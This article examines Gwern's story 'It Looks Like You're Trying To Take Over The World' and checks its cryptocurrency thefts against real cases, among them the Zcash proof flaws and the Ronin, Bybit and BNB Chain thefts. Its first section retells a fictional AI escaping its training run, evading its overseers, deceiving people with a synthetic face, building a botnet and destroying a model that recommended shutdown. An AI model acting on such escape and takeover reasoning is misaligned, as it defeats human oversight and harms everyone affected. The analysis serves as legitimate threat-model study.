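# Cryptocurrency theft and hijacked computers in Gwern's 2022 story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World"

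## What the story says: one week of money, servers and copies

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is a short story by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning and statistics who publishes on gwern.net. In the story, an artificial intelligence escapes from a company's training run. Within a week it steals cryptocurrency, rents servers with the proceeds, hijacks about a billion devices and runs copies of itself on them. Within a month it has wiped out humanity. The title refers to Clippy, the cartoon paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office that interrupted users with offers of help ("It looks like you're writing a letter"). It also refers to a thought experiment in AI safety about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole world into them.

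Gwern posted the story on 9 March 2022 on LessWrong, a forum long interested in AI risk, and listed it among that month's writings in his newsletter, *March 2022 News* (2022). He notes at the top of the LessWrong post, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, that the story began as a reply in another discussion. That discussion was probably the published debate between the AI-safety researchers Shah and Yudkowsky, which Gwern links among the places where readers discussed the story. The LessWrong post contains only the opening paragraphs, and the rest is on gwern.net.

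Gwern's stated aim is to help readers imagine a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from ordinary to overwhelming ability in days or weeks, using "solely known sorts of NN & scaling effects". NNs are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted in training. Scaling effects are the fairly regular gains in ability that come from giving a network more data, more computing power or more of those numbers. Gwern's preface limits the story to known kinds of effect but leaves the amounts open. The story is set in "20XX", with tenth-generation versions of Google's AI chips, networks that go on learning without forgetting what they knew, and a secret supercomputer far beyond anything of 2022. *Clippy²*, a notice on the forum Scanalyst, therefore goes too far in taking the aim to mean that the plot assumes no software still to be invented and no supercomputing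 power beyond what already exists. The same distinction between kind and amount applies to the story's thefts and break-ins, which can have a precedent in kind (a real case of the same sort of act) without a precedent in scale (a real case of the same size).

### HQU and the part of Clippy

HQU is a model in training at MoogleBook, a fictional technology company. A researcher there needs one more experiment to satisfy a reviewer, so he starts a run and goes out to the bars. The training software uses evolutionary search. It produces many candidate models, scores each on a wide range of tasks (the score is the "reward"), keeps the better ones and varies them. The tasks include games, predicting text, programming and using live websites. The run takes about a day on 4,096 chips, which keeps it under 50,000 petaflop-days, the reporting threshold set by an international agreement, the Taipei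 Entente. (One petaflop-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day.) Because the run doesn't have to be reported, nobody outside MoogleBook hears of it, and no staff are watching it at three in the morning.

HQU then suddenly becomes more capable and forms the idea that it is an agent being trained for reward by software. Its texts include an old web page about an AI called Clippy that behaves well until it can seize power. Learning to predict text makes a model good at working out who is speaking and what they would do next, and Clippy's situation matches HQU's own. HQU assigns a probability of 0.001% to being Clippy. It also works out that Clippy's plan ends with Clippy controlling the computers that set its reward, and estimates that this would bring a larger reward than any it has had. Even a tiny chance of so large a reward begins to shift HQU's choices towards what Clippy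 would do. HQU treats those choices as further evidence that it is Clippy, and the estimate reaches 0.1% and keeps rising. From the escape onwards, Gwern calls the model Clippy and its many networked copies Clippæ. He writes freely of what the model believes and wants. Late in the story he parodies the objection that such a system only "fake-plans", and he told a reader on LessWrong that the objection has no bearing on safety unless it identifies something the system cannot do.

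### From one rented machine to a billion devices

Clippy gets out through an exploit, a way of using a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend. The flaw is in a badly built website that HQU can reach as part of its training. Clippy uses it to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to the machine behind the site. The weights come to 50 terabytes, too little by MoogleBook's standards to set off the company's alarms. The new host is a rented cloud server with barely enough room, "a few dozen terabytes", and Clippy runs there as slowly as if it were on a laptop. The server's owner won't notice. Clippy then breaks into more machines with standard tools and divides itself among them.

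On Friday Clippy goes after money by attacking a new cryptocurrency, worth a few billion dollars in total, that relies on zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so a network can confirm that a payment is valid without seeing the amount or the parties. A flaw in the check can let a thief create coins from nothing, and the same secrecy hides the extra supply. Clippy finds such a flaw, inflates the currency by more than 20% and sells the new coins as fast as the exchanges will take them. It launders the proceeds through other currencies and through "mixers", services that blend many people's coins to hide where each came from. By Saturday traders and the currency's developers have spotted the huge sales and worked out the flaw, but Clippy has already cashed out. If "a few billion" means three, a fifth of it is $600 million at face value.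 Clippy has "several hundred million dollars" to spend on Sunday, so Gwern has it keep a good part of the face value.

Clippy spends the money on servers, buying all the cloud capacity it can find from providers, from resellers and through human go-betweens. It also gets some free research computing. Exchanges, banks and some cloud providers run identity checks known as KYC ("know your customer"), which Clippy passes with credentials stolen from hijacked machines. It has paid some of those machines' owners to let it in. Quotas, the limits providers set on what an account may rent, are harder to get around, because raising them can mean talking to a salesperson. Clippy takes the video calls with a synthetic face and makes small talk about bad webcams. By Sunday it is spending $50 million an hour, which would use up $600 million in twelve hours.

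The rented machines are of many types and poorly connected, which makes them bad for training a new model from scratch but good for searching many possibilities in parallel. Clippy now has more than 100 times its earlier computing power. Gwern estimates that each tenfold increase might add 200 points of Elo, the rating used in chess, which would raise an even chance of winning to about 75%. Clippy uses this advantage to find software flaws. A bug report about log files that will not decompress leads it to a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, Android phones and connected gadgets. The flaw is a zero-day, which means attackers can use it before the maker knows of it or has issued a fix.

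Gwern puts the number of vulnerable devices at "14 squillion", which Clippy filters down to about one billion that are individually powerful enough to be useful. The passage's only production figure is for separate graphics processors, at more than 100 million a year, so a billion would be about ten years' output. Clippy hijacks the devices with a worm, a program that spreads between machines without human help, and it crosses the internet in fifteen minutes. The resulting botnet, a set of hijacked machines (nodes) under one controller, multiplies Clippy's computing power by more than 10,000. The full model is far too big for a phone, so most nodes run small specialised versions, directed by compressed copies that are 99% smaller than the original and lose 1% of its ability.

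By now the money is running low. Some of the copies steal another half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency by spearphishing employees of a game company, which means sending them deceptive messages tailored to each person. On Tuesday Clippæ get into a private supercomputer that a hedge-fund billionaire commissioned for scientific research, through software used by his air-conditioning repairman and a dairy-herd service. On Wednesday people finally connect the hacks and the cloud loads with the botnet.

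| Step | Gain | Figure in the story | What must go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First night: website flaw | A first machine outside MoogleBook | 50 TB of weights; a host with "a few dozen terabytes" | The transfer, by MoogleBook; the new load, by the server's owner |
| Friday: counterfeit coins | Money | A currency worth a few billion, inflated by over 20% | The extra coins, for about a day, until Clippy has cashed out |
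| Saturday and Sunday: cloud servers | Over 100 times the computing power | $50m an hour, from several hundred million | Who the customer is, and where the money came from |
| Sunday: Linux flaw and worm | A botnet; over 10,000 times the computing power | 1 billion nodes | The flaw, for some hours; after that, the worm's purpose |
| Sunday: second theft | More money | Half a billion dollars | The theft itself, for a week |
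| Tuesday: private supercomputer | A fast headquarters | 500 TB of memory; a hoped-for speed-up of about 1,000 times | The break-in, by a team with "research grade" security |
| Wednesday: discovery | None | One node taken apart by analysts | Up to this point, the link between all the steps above |

The plot works even though some of its steps are discovered. Traders catch the counterfeiting within a day, and by Monday security researchers are studying the worm, but they don't realise until Wednesday that one culprit is behind all of it. Clippæ help to hide this by using forged social media posts to set the researchers against each other. On Monday LevAIthan, a model at a national laboratory, detects the danger in time and recommends an immediate shutdown. Its managers lack the authority to act and order a second check, but hijacked drones wreck the machine before the check is done. The discovery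 on Wednesday comes too late. The better-organised parts of the internet start to carry out old emergency plans on Thursday, the day Clippæ finish training a successor, Clippy2.

At the end of the week, Gwern adds up the hardware and states a 100,000-fold increase. HQU had 4,096 chips for a day, each equal to at least eight ordinary devices, which comes to about 33,000 device-days. Half the botnet working on research for seven days comes to 3.5 billion device-days, roughly 100,000 times as many. The botnet dates only from Sunday, so five days would be fairer, and the factor would then be about 76,000. Both figures depend on hijacked devices being available around the clock and being no less useful on a home connection.

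### Why Clippy does not hide

After escaping, Clippy considers lying low. A quiet approach over years or decades would give it better odds of success than a rush, unless MoogleBook has already noticed the escape, in which case a single hidden copy would be easy to destroy. Clippy is fairly confident that it is safe, since it is still running, but it cannot be certain, "and the rewards are enormous", so it chooses speed. In fact nobody has noticed anything, and Gwern calls the decision "the biggest mistake it would ever make", though he adds that any rational agent would arguably have done the same.

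Clippy's reasoning for a fast takeover is weaker than Gwern allows. Let *p* be the chance that MoogleBook has already noticed Clippy. Hiding works only if it has not, so the chance of success by hiding is (1 − *p*) times the chance that a patient takeover succeeds. If, for illustration, a patient takeover has a 90% chance of success and a fast one has 60%, hiding is the better choice whenever *p* is below one third. The size of the reward does not affect the choice, because it multiplies both options equally. Speed makes sense only if *p* is fairly high. Clippy has a reason to think it is, because a laboratory able to train it ought to keep careful logs, but on this reading it is wrong to assume that its makers are competent.

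Clippy's haste shapes every step in the table. It needs to stay hidden for only hours or days in most steps, but it has to take hundreds of millions of dollars and a billion machines at once. If it were patient, it could steal in small amounts but would have to stay hidden for years. Clippy also rejects honest business because earning money takes time.

### The links behind the text, and when Gwern added them

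Almost every phrase of the plot carries a link. Gwern also publishes the links as a separate list, in the order of the text, with 252 numbered entries followed by 77 Wikipedia articles. The entries include research papers, reports of thefts, social-media posts and his own essays. The page opens in a "reader mode" that hides links until the reader points at one, switches the mode off or scrolls to the end. Gwern explained in the LessWrong comments that he wanted the story to look like made-up technobabble on a first reading, and wanted readers to keep discovering on a second that a phrase refers to some paper or event.

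Some LessWrong readers criticized the story's links. One called them a "Gish gallop", the debating trick of making more claims than an opponent has time to check. Another argued that the linked paper on MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, does not show the ability Gwern cites it for, though a third reader disputed that. The links vary greatly in what they can support. For example, Gwern's line that MoogleBook's researchers can no longer count as low as 50 terabytes links to a parody video about life at Google, in which five terabytes is a laughably small amount. The video is not evidence that a real company would fail to notice a 50-terabyte transfer.

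Gwern has also kept revising the page, which matters to anyone who reads the story as a forecast. The opening on LessWrong has "anomalously high performance values" where the gwern.net text now has "anomalously high gain of function". A joke about Twitter as "the service formerly known as X" must have been written after the company changed its name in July 2023. The reader who complained about MuZero later noticed that Gwern had replaced the link. The LessWrong post has only the opening, and the longer passages that commenters quoted there come from the chapters on HQU's reasoning and on Clippy2. For most of the money and hardware, the best guide to which details came first is therefore the date of the event behind each link.

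By that test, the Linux flaw could have been in the story from the start. It is based on Dirty Pipe, a real flaw that its discoverer made public on 7 March 2022, two days before Gwern posted the story. As in the plot, damaged log files led to the discovery. The dairy-herd software comes from an 8 March news report about spies who got into American state networks through a livestock app.

Unlike the first theft, the second follows the robbery of Ronin, a game company's payment network. In both cases, half a billion dollars was stolen and nobody noticed for a week. Ronin's operators did not announce their loss until 29 March 2022, so Gwern must have written the passage in its present form after that date. The match is therefore not a successful prediction, but it does give this step of the story a real precedent.

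Gwern may well have added other late links to sentences he had already written. He cites the Nomad theft of August 2022 in a list of past hacks that "lost tens of millions", but the headline he links to puts Nomad's loss at nearly $200 million, which suggests that the sentence came first. He also links the synthetic face on the video calls to an August 2022 report of scammers who impersonated a cryptocurrency executive in the same way. That idea could also predate its link, since Gwern had other links to show that software could already generate convincing faces.

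In the LessWrong discussion, an anonymous commenter who works on zero-knowledge proofs objected to the flaw behind the counterfeit coins, which lies in the currency's use of floating-point numbers, the approximate decimals of ordinary computing. He wrote that nobody builds such proofs on floating-point numbers, because a proof that now takes about a second and tens of kilobytes would need minutes or hours and megabytes. Gwern answered that cryptocurrencies adopt absurd designs all the time, and that an inefficient design can be deliberate, since earlier scams had hidden behind obscure code. The story now includes the same defence, as Clippy learns much later that the currency's designers used floating-point arithmetic to disguise a back door. Gwern may have added this in reply to the critic, or it may already have been there. The commenter makes a good case that the design is improbable,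 but the theft would work with any flaw that lets a thief create coins unseen.

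## Records of cryptocurrency theft: has money been taken this way?

Clippy's first theft depends on a flaw that lets a thief create coins nobody can see. Developers have twice found such a flaw in Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in 2016 that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide the amounts and parties of a payment. There is no sign that a thief used either flaw before it was found, but Zcash's secrecy makes this hard to rule out. The second theft, from a game company whose staff fall for a trick, has a much firmer precedent, and thieves have since taken three times as much by deceiving people.

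### How a faulty proof lets a thief make coins

In Bitcoin every amount is public, so anyone can check that a payment passes on no more coins than the payer had. Zcash has public addresses too, but it also has "shielded pools", where the amounts are secret. Someone who pays from a shielded pool attaches a proof that the coins exist, belong to the payer and have not been spent before, and that no more coins come out than went in. The computers that run the network can check the proof but not the amounts, which are hidden from them.

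The rules are written as a long list of equations, called a circuit. A proof system is "sound" if nobody can produce an acceptable proof of a false statement. If the equation that ties the coins coming out of a payment to the coins going in were missing, a thief could put in 5 coins and take out 500, and the proof would still pass. The extra 495 coins would be obvious on a public ledger, but in a shielded pool the payment looks like any other, and the false coins can be spent like real ones.

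Soundness can fail in the general system that turns a list of rules into proofs, or in the rules themselves. Zcash has had one failure of each kind.

### The Zcash flaw of 2018

Zcash's original proof system, which followed a 2014 research paper, had a flaw. The system needed a set of public numbers, which several people had generated together in a "ceremony". The Electric Coin Company (2019), the firm behind Zcash, explained that the procedure in the paper produced some extra numbers by mistake. Anyone who had them could get round a consistency check and turn the proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. The published transcript of the ceremony contained the extra numbers, though the files that users downloaded did not.

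Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company, noticed the mistake on 1 March 2018, the night before he was due to give a conference talk on the ceremony. He told a colleague, Sean Bowe, who confirmed it, and the two told the chief executive, Zooko Wilcox. The company's technical head, Nathan Wilcox, then deleted the transcript from the web, and the company falsely said the deletion was an accident. The four kept the secret for almost eight months, even from the company's other engineers. Gabizon proposed an emergency change to the network, but the group preferred Bowe's idea of hiding the repair inside a large upgrade that was already planned. That upgrade took effect on 28 October 2018. In November the company warned the teams behind two other cryptocurrencies that had the same weakness, without telling them what it was, and it published the full account on 5 February 2019.

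The flaw was exploitable for about two years, from the launch of Zcash to the upgrade. Experts had studied the paper closely since its publication in 2014. A Microsoft researcher found a different mistake in it in 2015, and Zcash's own cryptographers tried to write a security proof for the system without noticing the flaw.

The Electric Coin Company thought that nobody had used the flaw because very few people had the skill to find it, few had downloaded the transcript, and a search of the ledger had not found a trace that an attack might leave. The company also relied on the balance of the shielded pool. Zcash hides what happens inside a pool, but the amounts entering and leaving are public, so anyone can calculate the balance by subtracting withdrawals from deposits. The company wrote that as long as the balance stayed above zero, it had detected no counterfeiting.

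A positive balance is weak evidence that no coins have been stolen. Suppose honest users deposit 100 coins, and a thief makes 30 false ones inside the pool and withdraws them. The public balance is now 70, which looks normal. Users discover the theft only after they have withdrawn those 70 coins and try to withdraw the 30 they are still owed. Even then, nobody can tell which coins were false.

That test can no longer be completed for Sprout, the pool with the 2018 flaw, because an upgrade on 5 November 2026 made any coins still in it unspendable. The Block's *Zcash's major network upgrade NU7 goes live on mainnet* (2026) puts the remainder at about 12,224 coins, worth some $15 million at the next day's price. Since the balance never reached zero, no honest owner ran into an empty pool. A large theft could have gone unseen only if honest owners had abandoned as many coins in Sprout as were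 stolen, on top of the 12,224. That makes a large theft unlikely, but because of the freeze, nobody will ever be able to rule it out.

### The Orchard flaw of 2026

The second failure was in the rules of Orchard, a newer shielded pool that opened in May 2022 with a different proof system that needed no ceremony. To check a payment, Orchard's circuit has to multiply points on an elliptic curve. One of the equations for this step was missing, so a payer could enter a false value and still pass the check. According to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026), a thief could have used this flaw to create an unlimited number of coins without detection.

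Taylor Hornby, the third of these authors and a security engineer who used to work for the Electric Coin Company, found the flaw on 29 May 2026. Shielded Labs, a Swiss non-profit organisation, had hired him that April to look for weaknesses in Zcash before criminals found them. Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability* (2026) links his appointment to a rise in security findings, including a critical flaw in Zcash's main software that had existed for about six years before a researcher using AI found it in March. Hornby worked with Opus 4.8, a model that the AI company Anthropic had released the day before. He also used it to help write a complete attack, which produced as many undetectable coins as he liked on a private test network.

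It is hard to divide the credit between Hornby and the model. He knew the code well, had built his own AI tools for the search and pointed the model at the right part of the system. But the flaw had survived more than four years and several audits by other experts, as the security firm BlockSec (2026) points out. Clippy finds its flaw alone and within a day, so Hornby's discovery is a precedent for the speed but not for working without an expert.

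The repair was much faster than in 2018. According to *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, a statement on the Zcash forum, Hornby reported the flaw shortly before midnight on 29 May, and engineers at the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL) confirmed it within hours. On 31 May they began to warn miners and exchanges privately. Anyone who read the new code could have worked out the flaw, so the engineers had the network switch Orchard off before they published the repair. The first attempt to switch it off failed, and the second worked about two hours later. The corrected circuit went live just after midnight on 3 June, four days after Hornby's report.

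### Whether anyone used it

The two groups of developers describe the danger differently, but their statements are compatible. ZODL's engineers write that there is no evidence that anyone used the flaw, that the total supply is safe and that the flaw could have allowed "double-spending" inside Orchard. Wilcox and colleagues write that nobody can prove by cryptography whether a thief used it. The engineers could check only what entered and left the pool, and a coin that someone spends twice is in effect one real coin and one false one. Zcash's "turnstile" rule prevents more coins from leaving a pool than went in. This protects the total number of coins in Zcash, but not the honest users of the pool, who would bear the loss.

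Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone used the flaw earlier, mainly because it had escaped many of the world's best cryptographers and because Hornby had the newest AI tools and moved quickly. This is some reason to doubt that an ordinary thief found it first, but not that a thief like Clippy did, since Clippy is supposed to be better at finding flaws than the cryptographers. Wilcox and colleagues also have an interest in Zcash's reputation, and they say that users should not have to rely on their judgement.

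Schneier on Security's *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (2026) concluded that no one can know whether the flaw was used to steal. A reader objected that a planned upgrade would let anyone prove that the supply was sound. The upgrade, Ironwood, opened a new pool with a corrected circuit at the end of July. Coins can still leave the old pool, Orchard, but can no longer enter it or move within it.

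Galaxy Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency investment firm, explained that if Orchard empties completely and the turnstile never has to stop a withdrawal, then no false coins ever existed. Any shortfall would fall on whoever leaves last. Galaxy's claim that any counterfeit coins are now "permanently quarantined" is too strong, because the turnstile counts coins but can't tell false ones from real ones. A thief who moves early can therefore withdraw false coins, as a user had already pointed out on the Zcash forum in June.

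Orchard held about 3.66 million coins when Ironwood opened, and about a tenth of them moved in the first two days. CoinGape's *Zcash Urges $300M ZEC Migration From Sapling Over Security Fears* (2026) reports that Ironwood held roughly 85% of all shielded coins by late November. So far no one has announced a shortfall at the turnstile. Each honest withdrawal makes a large past theft less likely, since the stolen amount can't exceed what honest owners still have in the pool. There may never be complete proof that nothing was stolen, because some owners will have lost their keys or forgotten their coins, as seems to have happened in Sprout.

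The size of the pool matters as much to the story as the flaw does. The coins in Orchard were worth about $1.7 billion in July, or roughly $460 each. At that price, the story's $600 million of counterfeit coins would have been 1.3 million Zcash coins, less than a third of what Orchard contained before Hornby's discovery. Observers would have seen the coins leave the pool and might have wondered why, but they could not have shown that the coins were counterfeit. Clippy's other figure, a fifth of Zcash's maximum supply of 21 million, fits less well because withdrawing that many coins (4.2 million) would have nearly emptied the pool.

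Zcash thus provides two precedents for the flaw and one for an opportunity as large as the plot needs, but none for the theft itself.

### The dispute over floating-point numbers

These two cases also help settle the argument on LessWrong about the story's use of floating-point numbers. The anonymous commenter's objection that these numbers would make proofs far too slow is based on how a circuit works. Its equations add, multiply and compare whole numbers, typically about 256 bits long. Fractions with a fixed number of decimal places are easy to represent this way. But the point in a floating-point number can move, so the circuit would have to reproduce every step a processor takes to handle that movement, using equations on whole numbers.

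He suggested more plausible flaws that would also have worked in the plot. One was a weakness like the one found in 2017 in Monero, another private currency. Another was a fault in the inner-product argument, part of the proofs that some private currencies use to keep amounts secret. The third was a break in the pairing curve, the special elliptic curve that Zcash's proofs then relied on.

Gwern replied that people build cryptocurrencies with absurd designs, and gave the example of one worth billions that used ternary instead of binary arithmetic. He imagined the floating-point numbers getting into the code by accident, through a copied library or a careless conversion. He called his choice of flaw optimistic, since floating-point arithmetic is hard to use safely and a real flaw would probably be more embarrassing.

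The commenter is right about floating-point numbers. Gwern gives no example of a proof system that uses them, and the accident he imagines does not explain how a currency with such slow proofs could have attracted a few billion dollars.

Neither man's account of where flaws come from fits what happened to Zcash very well. The commenter's example from Zcash was a break in the cryptography itself, but Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026) quotes Josh Swihart, the head of ZODL, as saying that the Orchard flaw was "in the handwritten rules, not in the underlying cryptography". In November 2026, the Zcash developers who want to retire the last pool that depends on pairings still called a practical break in the cryptography highly speculative. Gwern blamed careless newcomers. The Orchard flaw was a small omission of the kind he had in mind, but the people who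 made it were among the most careful in the field, and others checked their work for years. This supports the plot better than Gwern's own argument does, because it means Clippy would not need to find a badly run currency.

### The Ronin theft of March 2022

Gwern modeled Clippæ's second theft, which needs no mathematics, on the robbery of Ronin, a network that handled payments for the online game Axie Infinity. The game's maker, Sky Mavis, ran a "bridge" between Ronin and the larger Ethereum network. Players deposited ether, Ethereum's currency, or USDC, a token worth one dollar, and received matching tokens to use on Ronin, while the bridge held the originals. A Sky Mavis executive told Fortune (2022) that the bridge was in effect Ronin's bank.

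Nine computers called validators controlled withdrawals from the bridge. Each had its own secret key, and any five together could approve a withdrawal. The attacker got in through one engineer. According to The Block's *How a fake job offer*, which relied on unnamed sources, recruiters for a company that did not exist approached staff on LinkedIn. After several rounds of interviews, they offered the engineer a very well-paid job. The offer came as a PDF containing spyware, and downloading it gave the attacker access to his employer's systems.

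That gave the attacker control of the four validators that Sky Mavis ran, one fewer than the theft required. The fifth belonged to Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. According to Sky Mavis' *Back to Building* (2022), the company had asked Axie DAO for help in November 2021, when it had more users than it could handle, and Axie DAO had let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the attacker used it to get the fifth signature.

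On 23 March 2022 an attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC from Sky Mavis' Ronin Network bridge in two withdrawals. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis' Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* valued the loss at roughly $625 million. Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals. It learned of the loss six days after the theft, when a user complained that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether, then worth about $17 million. In April the FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

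The real theft was therefore larger than the one in the story and stayed hidden for nearly as long. It also took longer to prepare. Clippæ write their messages, deceive the staff and take the money in one Sunday, whereas Lazarus held several interviews with its victim before sending him anything harmful. An AI might write the messages faster, but it would still have to wait for the engineer to be free for each interview. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), which announced the loss, noted that most of the money was still in the wallet the thieves had sent it to six days earlier. Clippæ need their money for servers at once.

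### Coding flaws and stolen keys compared

Gwern supports his low opinion of cryptocurrency code with links to real thefts. Most of them involve smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out automatically when someone meets the conditions in the code. The table lists three of his examples alongside two larger thefts from bridges, Wormhole and Poly Network.

| Victim | Date | Amount taken | The mistake, in general terms |
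|---|---|---|---|
| Value DeFi | 2020 and 2021 | Up to about $11m at a time | Outsiders could distort the prices and formulas that set payouts |
| MonoX | November 2021 | $31m | A user could trade a token for itself and so drive up its price |
| Nomad | August 2022 | Nearly $200m | After an update, the bridge accepted withdrawals that nobody had approved |
| Wormhole | February 2022 | Roughly $300m | The bridge accepted a forged approval |
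| Poly Network | August 2021 | Over $600m | An outsider could replace the key that authorised withdrawals |

The first two amounts are far too small for Clippy's purposes, and Nomad's loss would have paid for four hours of servers at $50 million an hour. Wormhole is the closest known match for the method of the first theft. The thief used the forged approval to issue himself tokens that were supposed to be backed by ether held in the bridge, without depositing any, and then exchanged most of them for real ether. Like Clippy, he created money by getting past a faulty check. But the new tokens were visible on public ledgers, and people noticed within hours. The bridge's backer, Jump Trading, replaced the missing ether.

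The theft from Poly Network, which exploited a coding flaw, was about as large as the Ronin theft, which used stolen keys. CoinGape's *Ronin Bridge Hacked For Over $600 Million In Crypto* ranked the two together for size. The Poly Network thief returned nearly all of the money, so much less was spent than was stolen.

Hackers have stolen even more by deceiving people. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time. They broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers, and altered what Bybit's staff saw on their screens. The staff signed away control of the wallet, believing that they were approving a routine transfer. The hackers did not need a flaw in Ethereum or in Bybit's contracts.

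The Bybit theft is a precedent for the combined size of Clippy's two thefts, but not for their secrecy. Outsiders spotted the transfers almost immediately, and the company's chief executive confirmed the theft the same day. Of the thefts described here, only Ronin was both large enough for the story and unnoticed for days, and it went unnoticed because the owner was not looking. A private currency could hide a theft for longer, or even permanently, so records of known thefts probably understate how often counterfeiting of this kind succeeds.

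A few large cases account for much of the money stolen each year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted about $2.2 billion in thefts in 2024, with stolen keys responsible for the largest share. For 2025 it counted more than $3.4 billion up to early December, and the Bybit theft accounted for over two fifths of that. In the story, Clippy gets $1.1 billion between Friday and Sunday, made up of counterfeit coins with a face value of $600 million and half a billion from the game company. That is about a third of the total Chainalysis counted for 2025.

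## From stolen coins to spendable money: market depth and laundering

The counterfeit coins' $600 million face value is the number of new coins multiplied by the price before anyone starts selling them. Clippy needs to convert them by Saturday into money that a server company will accept. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* describes the whole conversion in one sentence. How much Clippy would really get depends on liquidity, meaning how much of an asset a holder can sell before the price falls sharply.

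### What a pool pays for 600 million coins

A liquidity pool is a smart contract that holds two assets, such as a new coin and a dollar token like USDC, and lets anyone swap one for the other. A seller doesn't have to find a buyer or open an account. Other people deposit the two assets in advance and earn a small fee on each trade. An exchange made up of such pools is called a decentralised exchange, and Uniswap is the best known.

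The simplest pools set their prices by one rule: the number of coins multiplied by the number of dollars must be the same after a trade as before it. Say a pool holds *x* coins and *y* dollars, and someone puts in *d* coins and takes out *r* dollars. Then

(*x* + *d*) × (*y* − *r*) = *x* × *y*, which gives *r* = *y* × *d* / (*x* + *d*).

For a small sale, this is close to the starting price of *y*/*x* dollars a coin. A large sale brings in much less per coin, because each coin sold lowers the price of the next.

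Suppose that Clippy's currency has 3 billion coins at $1 each, and that Clippy counterfeits 600 million more. If all the pools together hold 50 million coins and $50 million, the sale returns 50 × 600 / 650, or about $46 million, which is under 8 cents a coin. The first 50 million coins bring in $25 million and the remaining 550 million only $21 million, and by the end the price is about half a cent. Clippy can't get more than $50 million out of these pools even by counterfeiting a trillion coins, because *r* is always smaller than *y*.

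At a starting price of $1, the seller receives a fraction *y*/(*y* + *d*) of the face value. To get half the face value, $300 million, Clippy would need pools holding $600 million and 600 million coins, a fifth of all the honest ones. To get $500 million, it would need pools holding $3 billion and every honest coin in existence. "Several hundred million dollars" is therefore a lot to expect from a new currency that few people have examined.

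The formula describes one sale to pools that nobody else is using, and it leaves out fees, which slightly reduce the proceeds. It also leaves out centralised exchanges, companies that match buyers with sellers and hold their customers' money. These increase the proceeds by bringing in more buyers, but they can suspend an account that suddenly offers a large part of a currency for sale. Finally, it leaves out arbitrage, which also helps Clippy. When the price in a pool falls below the price elsewhere, traders buy the cheap coins with fresh dollars and resell them on other markets. This refills the pool with dollars, so Clippy can sell into it again.

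With arbitrage, the limit is the amount that buyers everywhere will spend before they understand what is happening, rather than the $50 million in the pools. A thief could sell a little at a time for months, but Clippy allows itself about a day.

### What counterfeiters have kept

Several attackers have created coins with a face value of hundreds of millions of dollars, or close to it, and then tried to sell them quickly. The largest sum came from a bridge belonging to BNB Chain, a network linked to the exchange Binance. On 6 October 2022 an attacker used forged proofs to obtain 2 million BNB, the network's own coin. Nansen's *BNB Chain's Cross-Chain Bridge Exploit Explained* values them at about $566 million, of which about $137 million reached other networks.

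The attacker sold hardly any BNB. Four minutes after the first million BNB arrived, the attacker began depositing coins as collateral with Venus, a lending service, and within minutes had borrowed about $147 million in three kinds of dollar token. The collateral came to 900,000 BNB, worth about $255 million at the price Nansen used, so the loans equaled 58% of that value. Venus valued the BNB at the market price, which had not moved because nobody had sold the coins. Borrowing against coins avoids the pool formula, but it works only if a lender already accepts the coin and has enough dollars to lend. A new currency is less likely than BNB to have such a lender.

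The attacker lost the rest because the network stopped. BNB Chain (2022) explained that its staff had to contact the validators one by one across time zones, and the halt came about three hours after the theft. Estimates of how much got out vary. The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million* cites the security firm SlowMist's estimate that $127 million was sent elsewhere and nearly $429 million was left behind. Fortune (2022) reported an initial official estimate of $100 million to $110 million, about $7 million of which was frozen.

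The March 2026 attack on Resolv is a closer test of selling under pressure. Resolv issues USR, a token that was meant to be worth one dollar, and an attacker with a stolen key created about 80 million of them. *The Resolv USR Exploit* (Sawinyh, 2026) puts the attacker's own stake at $100,000, while The Block's *Resolv's USR stablecoin depegs after attacker mints 80 million unbacked tokens* (2026) puts it at $200,000. As the attacker sold, USR fell as low as 2.5 cents on one exchange. The attacker received about $25 million in total, mostly in ether.

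According to OAK Research, the attacker still held about 36 million USR afterwards, worth some $2 million, or less than 6 cents each. The other 44 million had therefore sold for around 55 cents each. Resolv took about three hours to pause its system, partly because the emergency stop needed four signatures, whereas creating tokens needed only one key. Chainalysis, quoted in The Record, said the attacker sold the false money "before anyone noticed". Selling unnoticed would be ideal for Clippy, yet this attacker still kept less than a third of the face value.

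The worst return came from an attack in April 2026 on Hyperbridge, which connects Polkadot with Ethereum and other networks. DL News' *A hacker created $1.2bn of counterfeit crypto* reports that an attacker made a billion Ethereum versions of DOT, Polkadot's coin, and sold them for just over $237,000 in ether. With so many coins going in, *r* is almost equal to *y*, so the attacker took nearly everything in the available pools.

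Larger figures for Hyperbridge's losses include money that did not come from the billion counterfeit coins. *Independent On-Chain Investigation*, a post on Polkadot's forum, traced 108.2 ether to those coins and about 246 more to someone who had used the same flaw 53 minutes earlier to take ether directly. Hyperbridge's own total, quoted in BeInCrypto's *Hyperbridge Confirms Bridged Polkadot Exploit Was 10x Worse Than First Reported*, is about $2.5 million across four networks and includes losses from its incentive pools.

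| Case | Face value | Proceeds | Share kept | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Chain bridge, October 2022 | $566m | $100m to $137m | 18% to 24% | The network stopped after three hours |
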